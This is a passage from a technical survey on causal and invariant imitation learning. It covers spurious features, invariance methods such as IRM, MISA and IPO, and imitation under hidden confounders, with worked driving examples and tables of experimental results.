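| Mountain Car | 0 of 1 | Yes |
| Acrobot | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Lunar Lander | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Hopper | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Ant | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Half Cheetah | 4 of 5 | Yes |

DIGIC recognized 6 of the 16 copies. The identifier is much easier to recognize, because it is constant across the recordings from one environment and so cannot predict anything. Removing it still helps, since a network may learn an arbitrary weight for it that matters when its value changes. On Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the policy still received every copy, so any advantage over cloning that comes from recognizing spurious features there must come from recognizing the identifier.

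The table also omits the number of true causes that DIGIC removed by mistake. A policy that kept a copy of a true cause but lost the cause itself would do just as well in the original environment and fail in the new one.

### Can one environment expose a copy?

Chen, Liang and Lin attribute the missed copies to their strong correlation with the true causes. The way the copies are made suggests a more basic obstacle, though this is an inference, not a result from their paper. Suppose the driver responds to the gap, and a display shows exactly twice the gap. Given the gap, braking is independent of the display, as the causal graph implies. But given the display, braking is also independent of the gap, because the display determines the gap. The graph does not imply this second independence, since it contains an arrow from the gap to braking, so faithfulness fails.

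Causal discovery has known problems when some variables exactly determine others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) notes that the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, is unsound for a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which $X$ determines $Y$. *Factored space models* (2024) argues that in such cases there is generally no graph that matches all the independences. The argument that these cases have measure zero does not help here, because the copies are there by design.

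A rule that keeps a variable only if it adds information to all the others would discard both the gap and the display, as Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021) point out in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*. They call such features replaceable because each belongs to some of the smallest fully predictive sets but not to all of them. If Acrobot's expert uses all three copied variables, there are $2^3 = 8$ such sets, and only one contains no copies. Replaceability may also be why a standard test on de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar recordings rejected every variable, including the true causes.

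The matrix method also fails when one variable is an exact copy of another. Loh and Bühlmann's result requires every variable to have some noise of its own, and with an exact copy the covariance matrix has no inverse. A common fix is to add a tiny number to each diagonal entry. If we replace the chime in the earlier example with a display that shows twice the urgency, the inverse after this fix has an entry of about −0.2 for urgency and pedal and −0.4 for display and pedal. The display then looks more directly linked to the pedal than urgency does, only because its values are larger.

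Noise does not always resolve the ambiguity. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, constructs a case that can be adapted to a car in which the display has a small error, gaps are either clearly short or clearly long, and the driver responds only to whether the gap is short or long. Once either the gap or the display is known, the other adds no information about the driver's action, so the recordings fit a driver who watches the road and one who watches the display equally well. Peters knew of no method that could recover the correct graph from such data.

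DIGIC recognized four of the five copies in Half Cheetah. The expert may have ignored some of the copied variables, in which case DIGIC could correctly drop both the originals and the copies. If it used all of them and the copies were exact, DIGIC cannot have distinguished the copies from the originals by the independences in the data, so the result must depend on details of the network and its training.

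Recordings from a second environment would answer the question directly. If the display shows twice the gap in one car and three times the gap in another, the display's values are spread differently in the two cars, but the gap's values are not. Identifying this kind of spurious feature therefore requires variation between environments, although that variation does not help identify the chime as spurious.

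### Combining the two methods

Chen, Liang and Lin present DIGIC as a complement to methods that compare environments. On their two control tasks with an invariant spurious feature, IRM combined with DIGIC did best, while the IRM penalty alone did no better than plain cloning.

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives another example in which IRM fails. A spurious feature equals 1 for one class and −1 for the other in the first training environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the second. A classifier that uses only the sign of this feature makes no errors in either environment and satisfies IRM's constraint. The signs are reversed in the test environment, so the classifier is always wrong there. DIGIC offers no guarantee here, because the spurious feature is an effect of the label and DIGIC's search assumes that no feature is.

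The control experiment is weaker evidence against IRM than it seems. Bica and colleagues had already found that the IRM penalty generally did not help on similar tasks, even without an added spurious feature that stays the same in every environment. Showing that this feature caused the failure would require running IRM on the same tasks without it.

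## Learning the invariant state from images

A mask or a subset search needs a list of variables, but a camera supplies only pixels. A small color frame of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, and none of them is the gap. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that when each observed number mixes several underlying variables, no subset of the numbers contains only the causes. An imitator with a camera therefore has to learn the variables from the pixels.

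Bica and colleagues' encoder tries to separate a state that all environments share from the noise specific to each. Its design closely resembles that of an earlier method from reinforcement learning, where the agent also receives a reward that helps determine which parts of the image matter.

### One hidden state behind each picture

That earlier method assumes a block MDP, a Markov decision process in which the agent receives an observation $x$ that an emission function $q(x\mid s)$ produces from a hidden state $s$. One state can produce many observations, as when the same gap is pictured in sun and in shade, but each observation must come from exactly one state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one for each state.

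Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, consider environments that share the hidden states, the transition dynamics and the reward, and differ only in the emission function, as when someone moves the camera. The same picture also may not stand for different states in different environments. In a relaxed version, the irrelevant part of the picture, $\eta$, can change over time in its own way in each environment:

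$$p_e(x'\mid x,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\;p_e(\eta'\mid s,\eta).$$

ICIL assumes almost the same split, except that the action, and not the state, influences the noise.

A single frame violates the block condition if the closing speed matters, but using several frames can lead to the copycat problem. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any representation when different states produce the same observation.

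### Keeping the causes of the reward

An encoder has to treat some pictures as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues use a criterion called bisimulation, under which two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$ of equivalent states,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a).$$

Equivalent states thus give the same immediate reward and have the same prospects afterwards. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, for which a kitchen with new wallpaper is equivalent to the same kitchen with the old wallpaper.

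When the variables are already listed, their first theorem identifies a set that meets this criterion in every environment. The set consists of the reward's causal ancestors: the variables that directly determine the reward, the causes of those variables at earlier moments, and so on. Earlier causes matter because the agent maximizes the total reward over time. In CartPole, the reward at one moment depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting the total also requires their velocities.

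To find the ancestors, Zhang and colleagues run invariant causal prediction repeatedly. Suppose the reward in the braking scene depends only on the gap. The algorithm first looks for the causes of the reward and finds the gap. It then looks for the causes of the next gap and finds the current gap and the closing speed. Next it looks for the causes of the closing speed, and it stops when it finds no new variables. It never selects the dashboard light, because the light influences neither the gap nor the speed. Like invariant causal prediction, the method is slow when there are many variables, and its theory covers only linear relationships.

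An imitator cannot run this algorithm because the algorithm starts from the reward, and demonstrations contain only observations and actions. For this reason, Jabri and colleagues set aside all bisimulation methods for imitation.

Training on the reward also leads to different features than training on the expert's actions. Suppose the driver always slows down outside his old school. The school is a cause of his action but not an ancestor of the reward, so a policy cloned from the causes of the action copies the habit, while an encoder trained on the reward does not need to represent the school. Now suppose the driver never notices that his tires are worn. The wear is an ancestor of the reward but not a cause of his action, so an agent can learn to account for it from the reward but not from the driver's actions.

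Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires that environments never intervene on the ancestors of the reward, because such interventions would change the hidden dynamics. This is in tension with invariant causal prediction, which can identify a cause only if something disturbs it. In Zhang and colleagues' own linear test, the three training environments changed the noise of every variable, including the two that the method was supposed to keep. One way around this would be to let the agent behave differently in each environment, so that it encounters different states under the same dynamics, but an imitator that has only recordings of a single expert cannot do this.

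### From variables to pixels

For images, Zhang and colleagues train an encoder $\phi$ for the state, along with an encoder for the noise, by minimizing

$$J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H\big(C(\phi(x))\big).$$

The error in predicting the next observation, $J_D$, and the entropy $H$ of the environment classifier $C$ work as they do in ICIL. Instead of the cloning loss used in ICIL, the objective includes $J_R$, the error in predicting the reward from the state. The weights are $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$. Zhang and colleagues call their method MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction.

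They also bound how well a learned transition model $T$ predicts the next state in a new environment. If the model's error is below $\delta$ in the training environment, then its average error in the new one is at most

$$\delta+2L\,W_1.$$

$L$ limits how quickly the next state can change as the current state changes, and $W_1$ measures how far the distribution of the learned features shifts between the environments. Suppose the encoder recovers the gap exactly, $\delta$ is 0.1 metres, $L$ is 1 and every gap in the city is two metres shorter than in the country. The bound is then 4.1 metres, which is loose even though the encoder has found the right feature. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the bound's conditions are hard to guarantee in practice.

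Another of their bounds concerns the value of a policy, meaning the total discounted reward it earns. The value computed in the learned model differs from the true value by at most

$$\frac{J_R^\infty+\gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are the largest errors in the reward and the transitions over all observations, and $L$ now limits how quickly the value changes with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=1$ and both errors at 0.01, the difference is at most 1.99, which is small if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total can reach 100. Zhang and colleagues argue that the data needed to keep these errors small depend on the total number of samples and not on the number of environments. But the bound concerns the largest errors, and training can only reduce errors on the kinds of pictures in the data. If the encoder misreads the gap from a new camera angle,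 the bound may be too large to be useful.

### New backgrounds and camera angles

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with images on Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot. They trained a model to predict what happens next in two environments with different background colors, then tested it on two other colors. MISA predicted better than both a model trained on the pooled data and MISA trained on one environment. IRM started with a much larger error, which fell slowly, and Zhang and colleagues found it very difficult to tune.

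Zhang and colleagues also tested imitation. An expert controlled the robot using its joint positions and velocities, and the researchers rendered the recordings from two camera angles. The imitator had to predict the expert's actions from a third angle. Its error on that angle grew even with MISA, but much more slowly than with training on one angle or on both angles pooled. This is only weak support for using invariant encoders in copied policies, because the researchers measured the error in predicting actions and not how well the robot ran. They do not specify whether the encoder also learned from rewards in this test, so it is unclear whether an imitator with demonstrations alone would do as well.

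Their final test used reinforcement learning to swing up and balance a pole. As Bica and colleagues later did, they added an environment identifier and a scaled copy of a state variable. They also added noise to the original variable, which encouraged the model to rely on the copy. The scale was 1 or 2 in the training environments and 3 in the test environment, outside the training range. MISA lost much less reward in the new environment than pooled training or an IRM penalty did. Even without the added noise, pooled training failed to generalize from two environments.

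### Putting the invariance condition on the policy

Reinforcement learning solves the dashboard-light problem without comparing environments, because a policy that waits for the light never brakes and earns little reward. But the policy can still depend on other irrelevant features. If all the keys in training are red or green, a policy that would mishandle a grey key loses no reward for it during training.

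Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, apply the IRM condition directly to the policy, with reward instead of prediction error. Their method, IPO, looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a policy $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\Phi,\pi}\sum_e V^e(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}V^e(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

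where $V^e$ is the expected total reward in environment $e$. The constraint means that no other policy acting on the same features would earn more in any one training environment. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, classes IPO with methods that penalize shortcuts specific to an environment.

To solve this problem, Sonar and colleagues adapt a game from earlier work on IRM. Each environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of all of them. Training updates the policies in turn, changing each one to increase the reward that the average earns in that policy's environment. It aims for an equilibrium, where no policy can increase the reward in its own environment by changing alone.

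If the policies are linear, an equilibrium satisfies the constraint. Changing one policy while leaving the others fixed can turn the average into any linear policy. At an equilibrium, no such change increases the reward in that policy's environment, so the average must already be the best linear policy there. The same argument applies to every other environment.

In one test, the agent controlled a system with a 20-dimensional state. It observed the full state along with 1,000 distracting numbers, made by mixing the state variables differently in each environment. The table shows the average cost in a new environment (lower is better). The last row is for a policy that acts on the true state.

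| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooled training, larger two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Policy with the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO did best throughout, but with ten environments its cost was still about a third above that of the policy with the true state.

The key task gave a less clear result. An agent in a small grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. IPO and PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, were trained with red and green keys, and both scored 0.94 with those colors. With grey keys, IPO scored 0.85 and PPO scored 0.80. PPO's scores varied more across the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 0.03 for IPO, so IPO's gain in consistency is more convincing than its gain in average score.

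It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from the invariance condition. In the key task, Sonar and colleagues fed the whole observation to the policies instead of learning $\Phi$, because learning $\Phi$ had not helped much in the control task. The constraint then requires only that the policy be optimal in each training environment. Both algorithms came equally close to that, so the constraint hardly distinguishes between them. The difference with grey keys probably comes from how training with the averaging game selects among policies that are equally good on red and green keys.

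In a third task, a robot opened doors. The hinge friction was 0 or 0.1 in training and 1.1 to 1.5 in the tests. IPO's success rate was two to four percentage points higher than PPO's, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. But IPO learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs, while PPO used the outside of the hook in three, which is less reliable on a stiff door. Friction changes the transition dynamics, but hooking the handle is a good strategy at any of these levels. Sonar and colleagues assume that the optimal actions are the same in every environment, which is not true of driving on dry and wet roads. They leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

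We could adapt IPO to imitation by replacing the total reward with the negative cloning loss. That would give another way to optimize the IRM objective on demonstrations, but the agent would no longer learn by trial and error that waiting for the brake light earns no reward.

### When hidden variables can be recovered

MISA and IPO may find good features, but they don't guarantee that the features correspond to the real hidden variables. Hidden variables are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly recovers them, apart from some stated ambiguity.

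They often aren't identifiable. Suppose the gap $g$ and the brightness $l$ of the dashboard light, measured as deviations from their averages, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now consider the mixtures

$$u=\frac{g+l}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{g-l}{\sqrt2}.$$

The mixtures $u$ and $v$ are also independent and normal with variance 1, and a decoder that generates images from them can fit the recordings just as well as one that uses $g$ and $l$. An encoder may therefore learn either pair. Masks work less well on such mixtures, as de Haan and colleagues found when they rotated the MountainCar variables.

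A second environment can resolve this. Suppose the gap has variance 4 in the city, while the light's variance is still 1. The gap and the light are still independent there, but the covariance of $u$ and $v$ is now $(4-1)/2=1.5$. Requiring the hidden variables to be independent in every environment therefore rules out the mixtures $u$ and $v$. If the variances of the gap and the light had both risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the second environment would not have helped. So the environments must change the hidden variables in sufficiently different ways, a requirement similar to the one on the number and variety of environments for IRM.

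Khemakhem and colleagues, whose work Lu and colleagues extend, prove a general version of this for variational autoencoders, the family of networks that includes the β-VAE. Their result requires an additional observed variable, such as the environment's label. If the hidden variables are independent given that variable and follow distributions from a certain broad family, the data determine them up to their order and a simple transformation of each one. We cannot tell which variable comes first, or whether the gap is in metres or feet, but a policy network can learn to use any order and either unit.

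Lu and colleagues use both the environment and the prediction target as the additional information. They also let the hidden variables depend on each other, as a gap and a speed do. For imitation, the target would be the expert's action. Their assumptions about what may vary between environments are:

- The distribution of the hidden variables may vary, including that of the causes, so a city with heavier traffic is allowed. ICIL does not allow this.
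- The relation between the hidden variables and the observation must stay the same. A new camera angle is therefore only allowed if we count the angle as a hidden variable.
- The distribution of the target given its causes must stay the same, though Lu and colleagues note that it is enough if its average does. Drivers could then have more lapses in some cars than in others, as long as the lapses average out.
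- There must be no hidden confounders.

Once the hidden variables are known, Lu and colleagues work out which ones are direct causes of the target and train a predictor on those alone. They prove that this finds all the direct causes and that the predictor generalizes to new environments even when the relationships are nonlinear. Their method separates finding the representation from training the predictor, which avoids IRM's difficulty of solving one training problem inside another.

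In the later framework for imitation and reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues build an invariant policy, an invariant representation and invariant dynamics. They report better generalization than various baselines on synthetic and real-world data. The doctoral thesis *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation* describes the key idea as using the structural relationships between observations, states, actions and rewards to construct a representation without spurious features. An imitator observes no rewards, so it can use fewer of these relationships.

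*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023) also uses rewards. It sorts the hidden variables into four blocks by how they interact with actions and rewards, and proves that the blocks are identifiable. Recovering a block is easier than recovering each variable in it, and would be enough for a policy, which can use the whole block of relevant variables without knowing which number in it represents the gap.

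*Unifying causal representation learning with the invariance principle* (2025) shifts the emphasis in discovering hidden variables from causal assumptions to symmetries in the data, which are changes that leave some property of the data the same. A method could therefore recover the gap and the light perfectly and still need one of the causal tests from earlier sections to determine which of them causes the expert's action.

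### Invariant encoders for driving

Driving policies have to learn from demonstrations without a reward, so something else must keep the relevant information in the representation. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use additional prediction tasks for this in *Multi-Task Invariant Representation Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their method, MIRIL, learns a representation from driving demonstrations in various scenarios and passes it to four branches. One branch learns the policy, one predicts what is around the car, one enforces invariance across environments, and one learns the transition dynamics.

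Training the encoder to predict the car's surroundings encourages it to keep other vehicles in the representation even if the expert's actions rarely depend on them. The perception task can therefore partly substitute for the reward in MISA, but it trains the encoder to accurately perceive everything the labels cover, whether or not it matters for driving well. Causal-ACT, the robot policy that masks image features, still needs a reward signal because it uses episode rewards to choose its mask.

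Peng and colleagues report that MIRIL significantly improves generalization and decision-making. However, the perception and dynamics branches would probably help a driving policy even without the invariance branch, so estimating the contribution of invariance requires a comparison that removes only that branch.

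## When the expert sees something the imitator does not

ICIL and most other invariance methods assume that the imitator observes every cause of the expert's action. Suppose instead that the driver watches the brake lights of the car ahead, and the recordings contain the gap to that car but not its lights. At a gap of twenty metres, he brakes 90% of the time if the lights are on and 10% of the time if they are off.

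He drives the same car in two cities. In the first, traffic flows smoothly and the lights ahead are on in 25% of the moments at this distance. In the second, traffic stops and starts, and they are on in 75%. His own dashboard light works equally well in both cities: it is on in 99% of the moments when he brakes and in 1% of the others. The recordings then give these chances of braking at twenty metres:

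| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 30% | 70% |
| Gap, dashboard light on | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| Gap, dashboard light off | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The driver's rule is the same in both cities, but the gap no longer has conditional invariance. Adding the dashboard light doesn't restore it. Dropping the gap doesn't either if the lights ahead behave the same way at other distances, because the overall rate of braking then also differs between the cities. So no set of recorded features is invariant. The sets with the dashboard light come closest and also predict the action best, so an invariance penalty would favor the dashboard light, which it should remove.

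The problem arises even within one city. A policy that uses only the gap, cloned from unlimited recordings of the first city, would brake 30% of the time at twenty metres, exactly as often as the driver. But when the car ahead is braking at that distance, the policy would still brake only 30% of the time, while the driver brakes 90% of the time.

### When recordings are enough

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when an imitator can do as well as an expert who sees more. (This is not the Zhang of the block MDP work.) Their example comes from drones that film highways from above and miss the tail light of the car in front. Let $Z$ stand for the positions and speeds of the cars, $L$ for the tail light, $X$ for the driver's action and $Y$ for the reward, all equal to 0 or 1. $Z$ and a further hidden variable $U$ are fair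 coin flips, and

$$L := Z\oplus U,\qquad X := Z\oplus \neg L,\qquad Y := X\oplus Z\oplus L,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and $\neg$ swaps 0 and 1. The driver always earns a reward of 1. Substituting the first equation into the other two gives $X=\neg U$ and $Y=X\oplus U$. The action therefore looks like a coin flip to anyone who sees only $Z$, and a clone that reproduces the recorded probabilities perfectly earns 0.5 on average. No policy based on $Z$ alone can do better, because $Z$ contains no information about $U$.

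Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, including hidden variables. They call the expert's performance imitable if, in every structural causal model that fits the diagram, the recordings determine a policy under which the reward has the same distribution as under the expert's policy. An imitator that doesn't observe the reward can only aim to match the expert, which works well only if the expert is good.

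Their criterion for choosing inputs adapts the backdoor criterion, a standard tool of causal inference. We first delete every arrow that leaves the action in the diagram, so any remaining connection between the action and the reward comes from something other than the action's effect, such as a common cause. A set of inputs passes if the imitator can observe it before acting and if holding it fixed blocks all the remaining connections. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable exactly when such a set exists, and that cloning the action from that set then succeeds. Plain cloning is valid when the imitator observes all the causes of the action and no hidden variable links the action to anything else, because the set of causes then passes.

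The brake lights ahead fail this test. They influence both the driver's action and the outcome, since a braking car ahead makes a crash more likely. The recordings lack them, so nothing can block that connection. If the driver reacted instead to a billboard that had no other influence on safety, cloning from the gap alone would give the same distribution of outcomes as the driver's, because the reactions to the billboard would be noise with respect to safety.

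### An input that does harm

Adding an input can make a set that passes the test fail it. In another version of the highway example, the recordings also show whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car reacts to the same tail light as the driver and to the weather, which affects the reward but is not recorded. The front car's speed passes the test as the only input, but the set fails when the left car's braking is added.

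The left car brakes for two unrelated reasons, the tail light and bad weather. The expert's action depends on the tail light but not on the weather. Because the left car's braking predicts the expert's action, a clone that receives it as an input will use it. The clone's action will then vary with the weather, even though the expert's does not.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on drone recordings that they modified to fit the diagram. They measured the distance between the imitator's and expert's reward distributions by summing the absolute differences in probability. The distance was 0.0018 for the policy that used only the front car and 0.2937 for the clone that used both inputs. The causal policy had the correct diagram, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test how well anyone could draw one for a real highway.

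If no set of inputs passes, the probabilities in the recordings sometimes still help. Suppose that the driver's braking affects the outcome only through the gap one second later, and that the recordings contain this later gap. The imitator then only needs a policy that produces the same later gaps as the expert. If constant braking would keep the gap above twenty metres in 95% of cases, no braking would do so in 35%, and the expert manages 80%, the imitator should brake with probability

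$$\frac{0.80-0.35}{0.95-0.35}=75\%.$$

This policy matches the expert's outcomes without reacting to the lights ahead. To compute it, we have to estimate the 95% and the 35% from recordings that the hidden lights distort. We can do this if the recordings also include an intermediate step, such as the car's deceleration, that carries the whole effect of the pedal and that the lights do not influence directly. The 75% is correct only for the traffic in the recordings, and would be different in a city where the car ahead brakes more often.

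### Several decisions in a row

A driver makes many decisions, and an early mistake may or may not matter later. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to sequences of actions. The method checks the last action first, replaces the expert's rule for it with the imitator's, then checks the action before it in the modified diagram, and so on back to the first action. An action passes if some available set of inputs blocks the remaining connections, or if the action no longer influences the outcome once the imitator takes the later actions.

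For example, suppose a driver hears a traffic report on the radio, then picks a lane and later an exit. The imitator has no radio, but it passes a road sign with the same information before the exit. It may choose the wrong lane, which does no harm if only the exit matters, but its rule for the exit has to use the sign and ignore the lane. In the recordings, the lane predicts the exit well because the expert chose both after hearing the report, whereas the imitator chooses its lane without that information.

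Kumor and colleagues sampled 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In a diagram where a later action can make up for an earlier one, the imitator's result differed from the expert's by an average of 0.04% with the inputs that the criterion selects and 0.26% with all the observed variables. These differences are small, so the wrong inputs rarely do much harm in an arbitrary model. In a second simulation, with an adversarial model, only cloning with the selected inputs came close to the expert's result.

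### Sensors that differ

The backdoor criterion treats a variable as either observed or hidden, but in practice a camera may record the lights ahead poorly. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) distinguishes between what the demonstrator perceived, what the data collectors recorded, and what the trained agent will perceive.

Their example shows why a missing signal is dangerous. On a highway, the car in front moves into the fast lane exactly when the driver behind it slows down, since both follow an indicator light that the drone filming them cannot see. Someone with only the drone's recordings might conclude that the car in front adapts to the driver behind it. An agent that relies on this conclusion will hold its speed and expect the other car to stay in its lane.

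If we know how the recording sensor errs, we can often undo the error. Let $x$ be the true state, $a$ the action and $y$ what the sensor recorded. If the sensor's errors depend only on the state, then

$$p(a,y)=\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(a,x).$$

The left side comes from the recordings, and $p(y\mid x)$ comes from tests of the sensor. The equations are linear in the unknowns $p(a,x)$.

Take the driver from the two cities again, and suppose that a camera reports the lights ahead as on in 80% of the moments when they are on and in 10% of those when they are off. In the first city, the driver brakes while the camera reports "on" in 18.75% of all moments at twenty metres, and while it reports "off" in 11.25%. Writing $p$ and $q$ for the shares of moments in which he brakes with the lights truly on and truly off, we get

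$$0.8p+0.1q=0.1875,\qquad 0.2p+0.9q=0.1125,$$

so $p=0.225$ and $q=0.075$. The same calculation for the moments when he does not brake completes the picture:

| Chance of braking at twenty metres | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports lights on | 68% | 87% |
| Camera reports lights off | 16% | 42% |
| Lights truly on | 90% | 90% |
| Lights truly off | 10% | 10% |

A noisy record of the true cause is not conditionally invariant, even though the cause is. The camera errs at the same rate in both cities, but an "on" report is more likely to be false where the lights are seldom on. An invariance method given the camera's reports would reject them, along with everything else. Correcting for the camera's errors gives the same rule in both cities, and an agent that can see the lights accurately could use it in either.

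The correction needs at least as many distinguishable sensor readings as there are states. If the camera records nothing about the lights, we know only that $p+q=0.3$. Even if we also knew that the lights are on a quarter of the time, the driver might brake anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time when they are on. Etesami and Geiger give an algorithm that finds the full range of solutions in such cases. We also need to know the sensor's error rates, from tests or physics, and would have to measure them again if, say, rain changed them.

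### Instruments

Econometricians have long handled hidden causes with instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that influences the imitator's input, influences the action only through that input, and has no relation to the hidden variable. Suppose a gust of wind lasting several seconds pushes the car sideways and also tugs at the steering wheel. The car's drift from the center of its lane is $s=v+u$, where $u$ is the wind and $v$ comes from ruts in the road, and the recorded steering is $a=-2s+u$. If $u$ and $v$ are independent with variance 1, cloning by least squares gives

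$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}=\frac{-3}{2}=-1.5,$$

so the clone steers back only three quarters as hard as the driver intends to. If the recordings also measure the ruts, they can serve as the instrument:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v,a)}{\mathrm{Cov}(v,s)}=\frac{-2}{1}=-2.$$

This recovers the driver's rule without anyone having measured the wind.

A review by Tagor and colleagues traces this approach in imitation to Swamy and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to handle noise in the expert's actions that persists from one step to the next. DML-IL, a 2025 framework by Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, covers both hidden variables that the expert sees and ones that the expert does not. It aims to learn a policy whose errors average zero for every value of the instrument, $\mathbb{E}[a-\pi(s)\mid v]=0$. Zeng and colleagues also proposed instruments for sequences of actions in 2025.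 None of these methods needs a causal diagram. According to Tagor and colleagues, they typically assume that the hidden variable adds to the action, as the wind does here, or that its influence lasts only a limited time. The driver who reacts to brake lights would violate the first assumption if, for example, he ignored the lights at long distances.

The imitator can sometimes infer the hidden variable from what happens next. For example, when the car ahead brakes, the gap soon shortens. Tagor and colleagues cite a proof by Swamy and colleagues that a policy with access to the history can eventually match an expert who sees more, if the policy trains on its own behavior in the environment. Swamy and colleagues also found that methods trained on other data rely on misleading features.

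### A maze with hidden wind

The backdoor methods have scaled poorly to long tasks. The exact algorithm takes 4.1 hours to choose the inputs for an episode of 2,000 steps, and the list of inputs grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues instead run it on a short window of steps and reuse the result throughout the episode, which takes seconds. They prove that the selection stays valid if no influence reaches further back than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step.

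They then give the selected inputs to imitation methods based on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. In Causal SQIL, the agent practices in the environment and receives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for its own. Causal IQ-Learn instead learns values that imply a reward consistent with the expert's behavior. Both methods need access to the environment or a simulator.

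One test task has a four-legged "ant" robot walk through a maze in a wind that nobody observes. The expert knows which way the robot faces. The imitator has only a compass that the wind deflects. In the other, a humanoid robot walks through a maze during earth tremors, and a vibration sensor plays the part of the compass. The wind or tremors change between training and testing. The table shows how often each method reached the goal:

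| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Causal cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best method using all inputs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

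The choice of inputs decided the results in the ant mazes, where every method that used the compass failed completely. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert almost always failed, so the differences between methods there mean little. During training, before the wind changed, the methods that used the compass did about as well as their causal versions.

Leaving out a nearly accurate compass can reduce success. With the deflection reduced to 15% of its full strength, GAIL reached the goal of the medium maze in 80.5% of trials with the compass and 76.6% without it. In the large maze, even this small error mattered. The best method with the compass succeeded in 21.2% of trials, compared with 51.8% for Causal SQIL.

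The causal methods have the correct diagram in these experiments because Tagor and colleagues built the simulated worlds. They acknowledge that a missing arrow in the diagram can lead to the wrong inputs. The robot's orientation is also hidden, so the tasks do not fully meet the criterion for imitability and the causal policies only approximate the expert.

### A diagram, an instrument or several environments

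A smaller example by Tagor and colleagues suggests that an invariance method could have found the problem with the compass without a diagram. An agent chooses between an exposed route, which works only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which works three times in four. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, and the imitator sees only the wind-deflected compass and which side the goal is on. The wind blows a quarter of the time in the demonstrations and three quarters of the time afterwards. Under the windier conditions, a policy that follows the compass succeeds in 40% of cases. A policy that ignores the compass and copies how often the expert takes each route succeeds in 58%, the same as the expert.

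Tagor and colleagues prove that no reweighting of the recorded moments can repair the compass-following policy, which rules out the kind of remedy that Spencer and colleagues proposed for covariate shift. But if we had demonstrations under both winds, a test of conditional invariance would reject the compass and keep the right policy. The equations of Tagor and colleagues imply that the expert takes the exposed route a third of the time under either wind. When the compass points to that route, the expert takes it 60% of the time under the lighter wind and 14% under the stronger one.

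Comparing environments works here because the wind differs between them and affects the compass but not the expert's choice. It fails in the two cities because the lights ahead differ between them and do affect the driver's choice. For the two cities, the diagram would show in advance that the task is not imitable, though it would not fix the problem. It would also exclude the dashboard light, which is an effect of the action.

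The approaches ask for different things beyond the demonstrations:

| Approach | What someone must supply | What hidden variables may do |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance across environments | Several labeled environments that differ in the spurious features | Influence the action, if they do so equally in every environment |
| Backdoor criterion | The causal diagram, hidden variables included | Influence action and outcome, if observed inputs block the connection |
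| Sensor correction | The error rates of the sensors | Influence anything, if the sensor readings can tell their values apart |
| Instruments | A variable that shifts the input and is unrelated to the hidden cause | Influence input and action, usually by simple addition |

Data from several hospitals or cities is often easier to get than a trustworthy causal diagram of either. But a method that uses a diagram needs data from only one environment, and an engineer who knows how a compass works can draw the relevant part of the diagram without any data.

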